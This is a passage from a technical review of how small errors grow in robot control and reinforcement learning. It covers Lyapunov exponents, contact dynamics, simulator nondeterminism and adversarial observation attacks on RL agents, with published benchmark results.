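Young and Pugeault displaced the state rather than an action, but an action error becomes a state difference one step later, and the closed loop then acts on that difference in the same way.

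A Walker that takes no actions falls over, while a walking one has to keep its balance, so the difference between their exponents also reflects the different states they visit. The exponent of zero without actions therefore does not prove that the policies alone created the instability. The positive exponents do reflect more than a constant offset in timing or position, because a Walker that stayed half a stride late or a metre ahead would, on average, keep the same distance from its nominal trajectory and have an exponent of zero.

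To see whether chaos affected performance, Young and Pugeault also estimated the exponent of the reward sequence, treating it as a one-variable system. This exponent was positive in the walking and running tasks. For one SAC agent that did well on average on Walker Walk, some tiny displacements of the starting state removed much of the total reward. In the simple tasks the reward exponent was negative, even for the Dreamer V3 agents whose states were chaotic. These agents still scored 979 out of 1,000 for balancing the pole.

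Chaos prevents us from predicting a control system's exact state far ahead, but the state may still remain in a region where the reward is high, as it seems to have done when these agents balanced the pole. Young and Pugeault's conclusion that nobody can guarantee the worst-case performance of a chaotic control system is therefore too strong.

### Training for a lower exponent

Dreamer V3 trains its policy on runs generated by a learned model of the environment. Because the model is partly random, it can generate several different futures from the same state. Young and Pugeault generated three such futures and penalized the variance between them, using that variance as an estimate of how fast nearby states separate.

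| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
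| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six tasks but became negative only in Pointmass. On Walker Walk, the time for drift to double rose only from 4.3 to 4.9 steps.

They then added random noise to every observation in all the tasks except Pointmass. Agents trained with the penalty earned more reward than ordinary Dreamer V3 agents in four of these six tasks, but the improvements did not match the changes in the exponent. Walker Stand's exponent fell the most, yet its reward under noise stayed about the same, while Cartpole Swingup improved even though its exponent had risen. The penalty may have helped partly for reasons other than lowering the exponent.

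Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, traced the problem to rewards that leave parts of the state free. The reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy has little reason to correct differences elsewhere in the body. Their remedy starts with an agent that has already learned the task. They record 128 of its runs, choose the one with the highest reward as a reference, and continue training with a new reward:

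1 / (1 + κ²d²)

The variable d is the distance from the agent's next observation to a target observation in the reference run. The target is the observation that follows the reference observation closest to the agent's current one. The constant κ sets how quickly the reward falls as d grows. The agent therefore gets the most reward by staying close to the reference run and moving along it.

This reduced the exponent by factors of 8 to 56 for SAC agents on six Walker and Humanoid tasks. On Humanoid Walk, it fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, while the average reward rose from 920 to 940. At the new rate, a small difference grows about 30-fold in 1,000 steps.

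An exponent that small may not indicate exponential growth. If a difference grew linearly, by its original size at every step, it would be about 1,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, and the calculation would give an exponent of 0.0069. A test of this length cannot distinguish that from slow exponential growth.

In Young and Pugeault's results for agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, the exponent fell by at most about threefold, although they say it fell roughly tenfold here too. On Walker Walk, it rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change within the margin of error. A low exponent also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well. On Humanoid Walk, the PPO agents' exponent was only 0.012 before the extra training, far below SAC's, but they earned just 28 points out of 1,000.

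Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the method has limits. An agent that starts far from the reference run may not converge to it, and the reference run may itself pass through states that are hard to control. The new reward also covers only what the agent can observe.

### One wrong action in a manipulation task

In experiments published in October 2026, Goyal directly perturbed an action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a cube, hanging up a tool and opening a cabinet. The policies were trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. Some were trained for a single task, while the kitchen tasks used GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model.

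At each of thousands of states, Goyal added a random error to the arm's commanded movement for one step. The error's typical size matched the policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations. In one version of the experiment, the robot then replayed the remaining recorded actions. In the other, which covered the ten tasks with a trained policy, the policy chose a new action at every step. The runs with and without the error used the same random draws, so any difference between them came from the error.

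Goyal repeated this eight times per state and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the drift over a window of K steps. The slope is an estimate of λ for that state and window. Each state received one of three labels:

- *Unstable* if the slope was positive and steep enough to double the drift within the window
- *Stable* if the slope was negative and steep enough to halve it
- *Unresolved* if the slope was too shallow, or too uncertain for its sign to be clear

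The threshold was ln 2/K, or 0.029 for 24 steps and 0.087 for 8. The slope also had to be at least 2.365 standard errors from zero. An unresolved state may still be unsafe, because the robot may keep the whole displacement the error caused.

When the robot replayed a human or generated demonstration, the window had a large effect on the labels:

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
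|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0% | 21% | 0% | 70% |
| Tool Hang | 1% | 31% | 1% | 66% |
| Coffee | 6% | 18% | 5% | 42% |
| Open Cabinet | 1% | 3% | 2% | 74% |

Both columns for a given label come from the same runs. Drift usually grew quickly in the first few steps and then flattened out. Suppose it grows steadily to 2.2 times its original size in eight steps and stays there. The slope fitted over eight steps is 0.099, so the state is labeled unstable. Over 24 steps the slope is only about 0.026, so the same state is labeled unresolved, although the robot is just as far off course.

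Goyal thinks the geometry of the task limits the later separation. Some of the early growth may also come from the arm still responding to the wrong command, but the experiment does not test this separately. In either case, the short window measures the immediate effect of an error, and the long one tests whether growth continues.

With either window, no more than 7% of states were stable in any replay test, so these tasks do not generally have the stable dynamics that the earlier theorem on action chunks requires.

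Replanning at every step rarely made errors shrink, and only 3 to 88 states per task were stable over 24 steps. Stopping the growth would still be an improvement, but if the displacement from each new error does not fade, the displacements can add up over a long run. Goyal introduced only one error per run, so the experiment does not measure this accumulation.

The results also do not show how often the robot failed its task or which chunk length is best. Goyal suggests adding recoveries from disturbances to the training data, as noise injection does.

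### Recomputed actions inside a learned model

The choice between replaying and recomputing actions also matters when a neural network replaces the simulator. Lambert and colleagues tested learned models of a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor. They first gave each model the actions recorded in the original run, then had the controller compute every action from the model's predicted state, so a prediction error also changed the next action.

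The mean squared prediction error rose about tenfold in all three systems, so the typical distance between predicted and actual values rose by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. The controllers were standard feedback controllers with varied settings, not learned policies. Lambert and colleagues had thought controllers that respond only to the current state might do worse than those with built-in damping, but they found no clear trend.

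*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes errors that accumulate inside a model from closed-loop errors, where an executed action changes the real state and therefore the next real observation. Unlike a model running on its own predictions, a robot that keeps receiving measurements can correct its estimate. This experiment therefore does not show that feedback makes a real robot drift more.

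*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) measured how much those corrections matter by comparing six methods of estimating a simulated wheeled robot's position under 24 sensing conditions. When the methods had to predict 20 steps ahead without seeing any landmarks, the most accurate method differed from the one that gave the best path-following in 18 of the 24 conditions. When they received landmark readings while processing a recorded run, the most accurate method and the best one for path-following differed in only 5 conditions. A model's error in long predictions without measurements is therefore a poor guide to drift in a loop that measures its state regularly.

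### Why one rate misdescribes a task

Goyal found large variation between states of the same task, even with the window fixed at 24 steps. During replayed demonstrations of Lift, the middle 90% of slopes ran from −0.012 to 0.184, with a median of 0.015. If those slopes held throughout the window, drift would shrink by a quarter at the low end, grow by 43% at the median, and grow 83-fold at the high end.

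A robot may be able to recognise some of the risky states. Goyal trained a network to predict the labels from camera images and the arm's own position sensors. The network could partly distinguish states where replayed errors grow from those where they shrink, but was much less accurate at predicting how fast they grow or shrink. The effect of replanning was harder to predict because it also depends on how the policy responds.

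Sensitivity can also change sharply from one starting position to the next. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023), in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the exponent for simulated vehicles steering through a swirling current. The maps contain narrow ridges where vehicles that start close together separate quickly. These ridges divide the water into regions from which vehicles reach the goal with similar values of the control objective. The ridges move when engineers change how far ahead the controller plans or how heavily it penalises motor use. According to *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019), the variance of such local exponents can be large compared with their average.

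The choice of when to stop measuring also matters for reinforcement learning agents. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) measured exponents for seven simulated tasks without contact or friction, from the start of each run until the agent reached its goal. The exponent was −0.16 for swinging up one pole on a cart and 0.81 for three linked poles. These rates are for continuous time, so they are not comparable with the per-step rates above. SAC solved both tasks. The measurements leave out the balancing phase after the swing-up, when a successful policy has to keep deviations small.

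An exponent can depend on the disturbances as well as on the loop. Researchers who study human walking often record a single noisy run, find moments when the body was in nearly the same state, and measure how quickly the motions that follow diverge. They calculate a short-term exponent from the first stride or less and a long-term exponent from several strides later. Terrier (2026), in *The long-term divergence exponent and the temporal structure of step-to-step perturbations*, tested this method on two simulated walkers with no controller. Making successive disturbances more alike raised the long-term exponent in both, even though the walkers and the size of the disturbances stayed the same. A higher long-term exponent in such data may therefore reflect longer-lasting disturbances rather than a less stable walker. Goyal's paired runs avoid this problem because both copies receive the same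 random draws.

None of these methods finds the worst case. Young and Pugeault's procedure follows the direction of fastest growth, but they report the interquartile mean over 20 starting states, which leaves out the least stable quarter. The errors Goyal tests point in random directions, and averaging eight of them can hide one that does unusual damage.

An average over time can also hide the moment when an error does harm. Suppose a robot arm starts with a 1 mm error, which grows by 20% per step for 25 steps while the gripper approaches an object, then shrinks by 20% per step for the next 25. The average exponent over the run is −0.02, so the loop looks stable, and the final error is about 0.4 mm. But the gripper closes at step 25, when it is about 95 mm from where it should be.

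## Contact, rounding error and episodes that diverge

When a gripper closes on an object, the equations of motion change. The object rests on the table before contact and moves with the fingers afterwards. The equations also change when a foot lands, a box starts to slide or a sliding box comes to rest. A small deviation can alter when such a change happens, or whether it happens, so contact can invalidate most of the drift bounds discussed so far.

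A 1 kg box rests on a table, where friction can resist a push of up to half the box's weight, or 4.905 N. The box stays still if a robot pushes with 4.90 N but slides if it pushes with 4.91 N. If friction drops to 0.4 times the weight once the box is sliding, the box moves 49 cm in one second, all because of an action error of 0.01 N. Since the displacement jumps at the friction limit, no finite Lipschitz constant can bound how it changes with the push. If friction had stayed at half the weight, the box would have moved only 2.5 mm.

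### Carrying a deviation across a switch

Often both runs go through the same switch at slightly different times. The *saltation matrix* describes how such a switch changes a small deviation. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Saltation Matrices* for the common kinds of contact in robotics.

Let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the state's rates of change before and after the switch, policy included. The switch happens when some function h(x), such as a foot's height above the floor, reaches zero. At that moment the state may jump from x to R(x), as when a ball's velocity reverses. If DR is the Jacobian of R and ∇h is the row of partial derivatives of h, the saltation matrix is

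Ξ = DR + (F₂ − DR F₁) ∇h / (∇h F₁)

A small deviation δx before the switch becomes Ξ δx after it. The first term of Ξ maps the deviation through the jump. The second accounts for the short time during which one run has switched to the new dynamics and the other has not. That time is longer when the state approaches the switch slowly, so the second term is divided by the approach speed, ∇h F₁.

To extend the earlier product of Jacobians along a nominal trajectory to runs with contact, engineers multiply the Jacobians for each smooth stretch and insert a saltation matrix at each switch. The result holds only for neighbouring runs that go through the same switches in the same order. If two feet land at once, either could land first in a neighbouring run, so the calculation needs a more general derivative.

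Some switches have no effect on small deviations. When a foot lifts off, the contact force fades to zero before contact ends, so the dynamics do not change abruptly and Ξ leaves deviations unchanged. The same is true when an object starts to slide, if friction is equally strong before and after. Kong and colleagues warn that Ξ is very sensitive to errors in the friction model when friction changes, as it does for the box above.

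### A bouncing ball

Suppose a ball hits the floor at speed w and rebounds at speed rw, where r is between 0 and 1. A second ball follows at the same velocity but a small distance δ higher, so it lands δ/w later. By then the first ball has risen rδ, so the second is now lower.

Their velocities also differ. During the delay, gravity adds gδ/w to the second ball's falling speed, which the bounce turns into extra upward speed of rgδ/w. Over the same time, gravity takes gδ/w off the first ball's upward speed. If the second ball's upward velocity also differed by η before the impact, the deviations after both bounces are

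height: −rδ

velocity: (1 + r)(g/w)δ − rη

These are the two rows of the saltation matrix. With r = 0.8, a height difference of 1 mm becomes a velocity difference of 5.9 mm/s if the ball lands at 3 m/s, and 59 mm/s if it lands at 0.3 m/s.

Impacts do not always make errors grow exponentially. If the ball loses no energy, multiplying the matrices for many bounces and the flights between them gives drift that grows only in proportion to the number of bounces. Curved surfaces can amplify errors much more. If a tiny ball hits a fixed round post of radius 1 cm almost head-on, a sideways error of δ changes its direction by 2δ/(1 cm). After another 10 cm of travel, the sideways error is 21δ, and a second post can multiply it again.

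### When an impact becomes a graze

A falling ball cannot miss the floor, but a ball thrown upwards can miss the ceiling. To reach a ceiling 2 m above, it needs a launch speed of 6.264 m/s. At exactly that speed it touches the ceiling with zero velocity and falls back, which is a *graze*. Now compare it with balls thrown slightly slower or faster, again with r = 0.8:

| Launch speed | Speed at the ceiling | Velocity difference afterwards | Amplification |
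|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s slower | No impact | 1 mm/s | 1 |
| 1 mm/s faster | 112 mm/s | 200 mm/s | 200 |
| 0.001 mm/s faster | 3.5 mm/s | 6.4 mm/s | 6,400 |

When the ball that was 1 mm/s faster gets back to the floor, the grazing ball is still about 13 cm above it.

The saltation matrix for the ceiling has the same entry as before, (1 + r)g/w, apart from its sign. This entry grows without limit as the impact speed w approaches zero, and the matrix does not exist at the graze. The drift is still finite because w is proportional to the square root of the extra launch speed, so making the error a thousand times smaller makes the drift about 32 times smaller.

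Arne Nordmark found this pattern in mechanical oscillators that hit a wall. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) explains that the map from one cycle to the next is linear when the oscillator misses the wall but has a square-root term when it hits. In *Stochastic Regular Grazing Bifurcations* (2012), Simpson, Hogan and Kuske added random noise and found that when the oscillator barely touches or barely misses the wall, the spread of states can be proportional to the square root of the noise. Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 may then reduce the spread only by a factor of 10.

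A single graze can stretch a deviation enormously without making the long-run motion chaotic. Goodman and Simpson (2026), in *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit*, simulated a block on a spring, driven against a wall by a periodic force. Near a graze they found both chaos and stable repeating motions, depending on the driving frequency and the energy each impact absorbs. At certain resonant frequencies, the square-root term disappears when the motion is followed over several cycles. According to Simpson and Ghosh (2026), in *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited*, this explains why some physical experiments showed no chaos just past the graze. None of these oscillators was controlled by a policy that reacted to the oscillator's state.

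### Contact that removes drift

Contact can also eliminate deviations. Kong and colleagues use the saltation matrix to show that when an object hits a frictionless wall without bouncing and then slides along it, the contact removes any small deviation perpendicular to the wall, in both position and velocity. Deviations along the wall stay the same.

A second wall can remove the errors that the first wall leaves. Suppose a robot pushes a part towards the corner of a tray, and the part's starting position is wrong by 3 mm in one direction and 2 mm in the other. Each wall removes one error, so the part ends up in the corner without any sensor measuring where it was. This works only if the robot keeps pushing and the part doesn't jam or miss a wall.

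In 1988, Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason used the walls of a tray this way to reorient a tool without sensory feedback, as *Robust Pushing* (2024) recounts. Mason also studied pushing as a kind of mechanical funnel that reduces uncertainty. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) simulates a similar case, in which two parallel jaws squeeze a part from different starting poses. It also notes that an object may move as the fingers close and end up in an unplanned pose. So whether a grasp absorbs errors, as the SegDiff proof assumes, depends on the shapes, the friction and the direction of the push.

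### The same run on two processors

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order of operations can affect the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Two processors can therefore produce slightly different results from the same program.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (June 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues compared robot simulations that had the same policy, random seed, starting state and code, and differed only in the processor. In one task from the LIBERO benchmark, they replaced an AMD CPU with an Intel one and kept the same type of GPU. The first difference appeared in the simulator's state at step 0. It reached the camera images at step 54, the policy's actions at step 58, and the reward and end-of-episode signals at step 88.

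The policy took identical actions in both runs until step 58, so its response to the changing state cannot have caused the early divergence. Jiang and colleagues traced the growth in divergence to contact involving a bowl. While the robot grasped and lifted the bowl, the bowl and the table had a different type of contact in each run.

They made the same comparison for ten LIBERO tasks and three other benchmarks, and also tried changing only the GPU. Repeating a run on the same machine gave identical results.

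| Benchmark | Different CPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | State diverged in 10 of 10 tasks, images and actions in 5 | Actions diverged at step 10, then state and outcome signals |
| CALVIN | No divergence in 50 pairs of runs | Actions diverged at step 0, then state |
| SimplerEnv | Actions and state diverged at step 0, outcome signals at step 38 | Actions and state diverged from step 0, but both runs failed |
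| RoboCasa | State diverged immediately, outcome signals at step 19 | Actions and state diverged in the first steps, outcome signals at step 18 |

In the 50 matching pairs, both CPUs produced exactly the same numbers, so there was no initial difference to grow. The matches are therefore not evidence that CALVIN is insensitive to small errors. Changing the GPU created a difference in the policy's first action, and the states then diverged. These comparisons cover only a few machines and record when differences first appeared, not how fast they grew.

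### Identical starts in seven simulators

In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence in centimetres, with no policy in the loop. A steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and the simulator records where the cubes are after five seconds. They ran 16 copies of this scene at once in each of seven GPU simulators and repeated each run ten times. All copies started in the same state, and the random seeds were fixed.

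Two copies were compared by pairing each cube in one with a cube in the other so that the average distance between partners was as small as possible. Two runs were compared the same way, after pooling the cubes from all 16 copies in each run.

| Simulator | Average distance between copies in one run (cm) | Average distance between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 |
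| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 |

In Isaac Lab, ManiSkill and MuJoCo Warp, cubes in copies that should have been identical ended up more than two cube widths apart on average. The distance between the same cube in two copies may be even larger, because the pairing ignores which cube is which. Madrona's figures are less informative because its cubes had too little friction to stop properly and slid far across the plane.

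Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition, which affects the rounding, can vary. The resulting tiny difference can change the order in which the simulator handles contacts, or when its solver stops, and later collisions amplify the effect. In the example of the round posts, a position just under 1 m has a rounding error of up to 30 nanometres in single precision, the 32-bit number format common on GPUs. If every collision multiplies the error by 21, an error of 30 nanometres grows to about 6 mm after four collisions.

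Genesis and MJX gave the same result every time, but the collision may still be unstable. A deterministic simulator repeats its rounding errors exactly, and a slightly different push could scatter the cubes differently. The results come from a single computer, so the spread may differ on other hardware.

Restarting a simulation partway through can also make it diverge from the original run. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, replayed robot episodes exactly by starting from the beginning and applying every recorded motor command. But when they restored a saved state during contact in PhysX, the physics engine behind Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the new run diverged from the original by millimetres to centimetres. Experiments that measure drift from saved states therefore need a control run with no added error.

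### Single episodes and averages

Changing the CPU sometimes changed the outcome of a LIBERO episode. For such an episode, no practical certificate with a positive bound on action deviation can guarantee the outcome. Action errors that move the robot no more than rounding does could change it, and any bound usable for a real motor would allow far larger errors.

Even a guarantee that actions do not change is not enough to keep states identical across machines. The earlier argument for discrete actions assumed that the same action leads to exactly the same next state, but in the LIBERO comparison, the actions matched for 58 steps while the states did not. A certificate for every state on one machine's path may therefore not cover the states on another's.

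Average success rates can still be steady when individual outcomes change, because some episodes switch from failure to success and others from success to failure. When *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) repeated 200 simulated episodes, nine outcomes changed, but the success rate moved by only 0.5 percentage points. In another of the study's set-ups, repeated runs on two GPUs and two host computers matched on every episode. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting states for LIBERO and ran each of three policies 10,000 times. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point.

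Policies that sample their actions also add variation. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fixed all the randomness in the simulator but not in the policy. Average success still varied by about 2–3% between repetitions.

Averages over few episodes are much less reliable. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues reran a published policy on 50 household tasks in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), using the official seeds and ten trials per task. On three tasks, the average score differed from the published one by more than 27%. They suspect that small differences in the simulator, including in lighting and shadows, were the cause. But if each trial were an independent coin toss, two ten-trial averages would typically differ by about 22 percentage points. A few gaps of this size among 50 tasks could so occur even if the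 long-run average had not changed, although they do show that individual trials were not repeatable.

Physical robots vary in the same way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained policies twice on a low-cost arm, and 40 of 120 placements had a different outcome the second time.

Running more episodes does not average out simulator errors that favour one outcome. Zhou and colleagues found that a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection sometimes made it report an overlap of about 2 cm between a can and the wall of its basket when the two were not touching. The engine removed the false overlap in a single step, which threw the can out at several metres per second. With a smaller threshold, one policy's success on five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100 episodes. They also replayed the recorded actions from another set of this policy's episodes on the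 same tasks, with the engine removing false overlaps more slowly. Among the affected episodes, 21 failures became successes and 10 successes became failures, so the errors had not cancelled out in the average.

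## Attack experiments that compare action change with lost reward

An attacker looks for the error that does the most damage, whereas rounding errors and the random errors in Goyal's tests are not chosen to cause harm. In a typical attack experiment, researchers fix the policy, the task and the largest error allowed in each reading, and vary only how the attacker chooses the error. One attacker may try to change the action as much as possible, while another tries to lower the long-run reward. Comparing the two attacks shows how well the size of an action change predicts harm.

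The unstable system from earlier, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) with u = 0.6x, shows why the two aims differ. A sensor error of 0.01 changes the action by 0.006 whether the reading is too high or too low, so an attacker who cares only about the size of the change has no reason to prefer either direction. If this attacker picks a direction at random at each step, the drift after 50 steps is typically about 1.5. An attacker who always pushes the state away from zero changes each action by the same amount but causes the drift of 7 calculated earlier.

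### How each attack chooses its errors

Zhang and colleagues introduced the *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack in 2020. It searches the allowed readings for the one that moves the policy's mean action furthest, relative to the spread of its random actions. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it may miss the largest possible change.

Their other attack, *robust Sarsa*, uses a network trained on recorded runs of the policy to estimate Q(x, u), the future reward after action u in state x. The attacker then searches for the reading that makes the policy choose an action with the lowest possible estimated value in the true state. Such estimates can jump when the action changes slightly, which would mislead the search, so the training penalises those jumps. Q is estimated for correct readings after the current step, so the search does not account for the errors the attacker will add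 later.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, the *learned adversary*, which receives the true state and outputs an error for every reading the agent gets. The adversary can plan ahead, choosing an error that has little immediate effect but steers the agent towards a state where later errors do more harm. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the agent's network.

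*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack with two parts. A learned "director" picks the action that the attack will try to make the agent take, and an "actor" searches for the allowed set of readings that brings the agent closest to that action. The simulated Ant has 111 readings but only eight motors, so the director has far fewer numbers to choose than an adversary that sets every reading. However, the actor needs access to the agent's network.

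Sun and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of actions, there is always a worst-case attack that pushes the action probabilities as far as possible in a particular direction. With continuous motor commands, the largest push may not do the most harm, even in the most harmful direction. If a post stands a metre to the left of a car's path, an error that moves the car one metre left is worse than one that moves it three metres left, past the post.

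### Rewards for the same agents

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on the agents from the 2021 study, which makes a direct comparison possible. The limit applies to each reading after division by its standard deviation, so a limit of 0.15 lets every reading be wrong by 15% of its usual variation at once. The rewards are averages over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Limit | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
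|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD did more damage than random noise but less than every attack guided by future reward. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the robust Sarsa attack made the robots stop, while the learned adversary made them move backwards.

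Some of this advantage comes from trying more attacks. For each agent, the 2021 study reports the strongest of 30 robust Sarsa attacks and the strongest of 100 to 200 learned adversaries. The learned attacks also fall short of the true worst case. In theory, the best possible PA-AD attack is at least as damaging as any other, but the PA-AD attack trained on HalfCheetah did less damage than the learned adversary, so training cannot have found the best attack.

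The order also varies between agents. In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked other agents, including some trained with DDPG, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies:

| Agent | Limit | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 3,302 | 2,745 | 606 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
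| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 | 180 | 336 |
| Reacher, DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 |

On the pendulum task, the agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright. The pole stayed up for all 1,000 steps under MAD but fell after about 92 under robust Sarsa. It also stayed up under a hybrid attack that combined the two aims. On Ant and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, MAD did more damage than robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa depends on an estimate of future reward, which may have been poor for those agents.

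The differences can be just as large in games. Sun and colleagues attacked a Pong agent that normally wins 21–0, changing each pixel by at most a twentieth of a grey level, which is less than an ordinary 8-bit image can represent. Under an attack that maximised the change in its action probabilities, the agent still won by 15 points on average. PA-AD made it lose every point. The learned adversary barely affected the score, probably because it had to choose a separate error for every pixel.

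### Small certified changes and large losses

Zhang and colleagues' training penalty, which discourages large action changes, allows a more direct test. For DDPG agents trained with it, they computed per-step certificates and also recorded the lowest average reward under five attacks. The certified change below is an average over the states in 50 episodes, on a scale where each motor command runs from −1 to 1:

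| Task | Certified limit on action change | Reward without attack | Lowest reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.050 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 0.169 | 4,540 | 1,986 |
| Ant | 0.181 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Reacher | 0.202 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.787 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Hopper agent had the tightest certificate and lost 62% of its reward, while the pendulum agent had the loosest and lost none. A small certified change in action therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward. The table doesn't show that tighter certificates cause larger losses, because the tasks differ in their motors and in the errors they allow, and a certified limit can be well above the true change.

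Within a single task, the penalty helped. The lowest reward for ordinary DDPG agents was 606 on Hopper and 142 on Ant, compared with 1,202 and 1,820 for agents with the penalty.

Later attacks exposed more weaknesses. Besides the penalty, the 2021 study tried ATLA, which trains the agent and a learned adversary in turn. Its strongest version also uses the penalty and gives the agent a memory of earlier readings. A small maze shows why memory can help. An adversary that shifted the agent's reading by one square could make an otherwise perfect policy walk into traps repeatedly, but a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward. Sun and colleagues then replaced the learned adversary in this training with PA-AD. On Ant, with a limit of 0.15, the three defences gave these results:

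| Training | No attack | MAD | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on action change | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

MAD hardly affected any of these agents, and the first agent earned more reward under MAD than without an attack. All three would have appeared robust in a test that used only MAD.

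### Choosing when to attack

Most of these attackers could make an error of the full size at every step. If they have to divide a fixed total between steps, timing matters too. Suppose an attacker can add errors to the actions of the scalar system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with sizes that total at most 0.5 over 50 steps. Spreading the errors evenly gives the same final drifts as before, 11.6 if the agent replays recorded actions and less than 0.02 with the feedback u = −0.6x. Against replayed actions, the attacker causes the most final drift, 53, by putting the whole 0.5 into the first action. With the feedback, the last action is the best target because the feedback removes earlier errors.

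In 2020, Xian Yeow Lee and colleagues attacked actions directly, so the policy's sensitivity to changes in its observations did not affect the comparison. Their short-sighted attacker had a separate limit on how much it could change the action at each step. Their look-ahead attacker had a single limit on the total change over several steps, and used a model of the dynamics to decide how to distribute it. With the same total change allowed, the look-ahead attacker reduced the reward significantly more. Part of that advantage may come from being able to make a larger change in a single step rather than from predicting its effects.

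In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues studied the timing of attacks on agents playing five Atari games. They attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another, assuming that the choice mattered most then. Attacking at about a quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking at every step. The number of steps at which an attacker can change the action is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own, because the damage also depends on which steps they are.

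The effect of an attack also depends on which readings it changes. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that a large change in behaviour may reduce reward only slightly, because the agent can often earn the same reward with other actions. Their example is a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread errors over all its readings, the robot strayed slightly but still arrived. When they concentrated the same error budget on readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. The example shows only one path for each attack, but it is consistent with the differences between attacks in the other experiments.

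### A much larger set of attackers

Andam and colleagues repeated the robot tests in September 2026 with far more attackers. For each of eight training methods on three robots, they trained 432 robust Sarsa attacks, 600 learned adversaries and 1,296 PA-AD attacks. Attacking one agent took about 1,382 CPU-hours.

PA-AD was the most damaging attack for only three of the 24 agents, even though it had the most attempts. Robust Sarsa was the most damaging for 13 and the learned adversary for eight, although many of the gaps between attacks were small. The ranking in Sun and colleagues' experiments therefore does not hold for every agent. Testing with a single attack can also be misleading. For example, one Walker2d agent earned 2,667 under robust Sarsa and 3,108 under the learned adversary, but only 1,603 under PA-AD.

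In the same tests on Walker2d, the reward of an agent trained with only a penalty on action change fell from 6,129 to 401 under the strongest attack. With only WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with a good estimated worst-case reward, it fell from 6,403 to 185. An agent trained with both earned 4,800 without an attack and at least 4,444 under attack. Limiting action change seems to work much better when training also considers which actions are dangerous. However, Andam and colleagues first selected agents by their reward without attack, which may have favoured weak penalties when the penalty was used alone.

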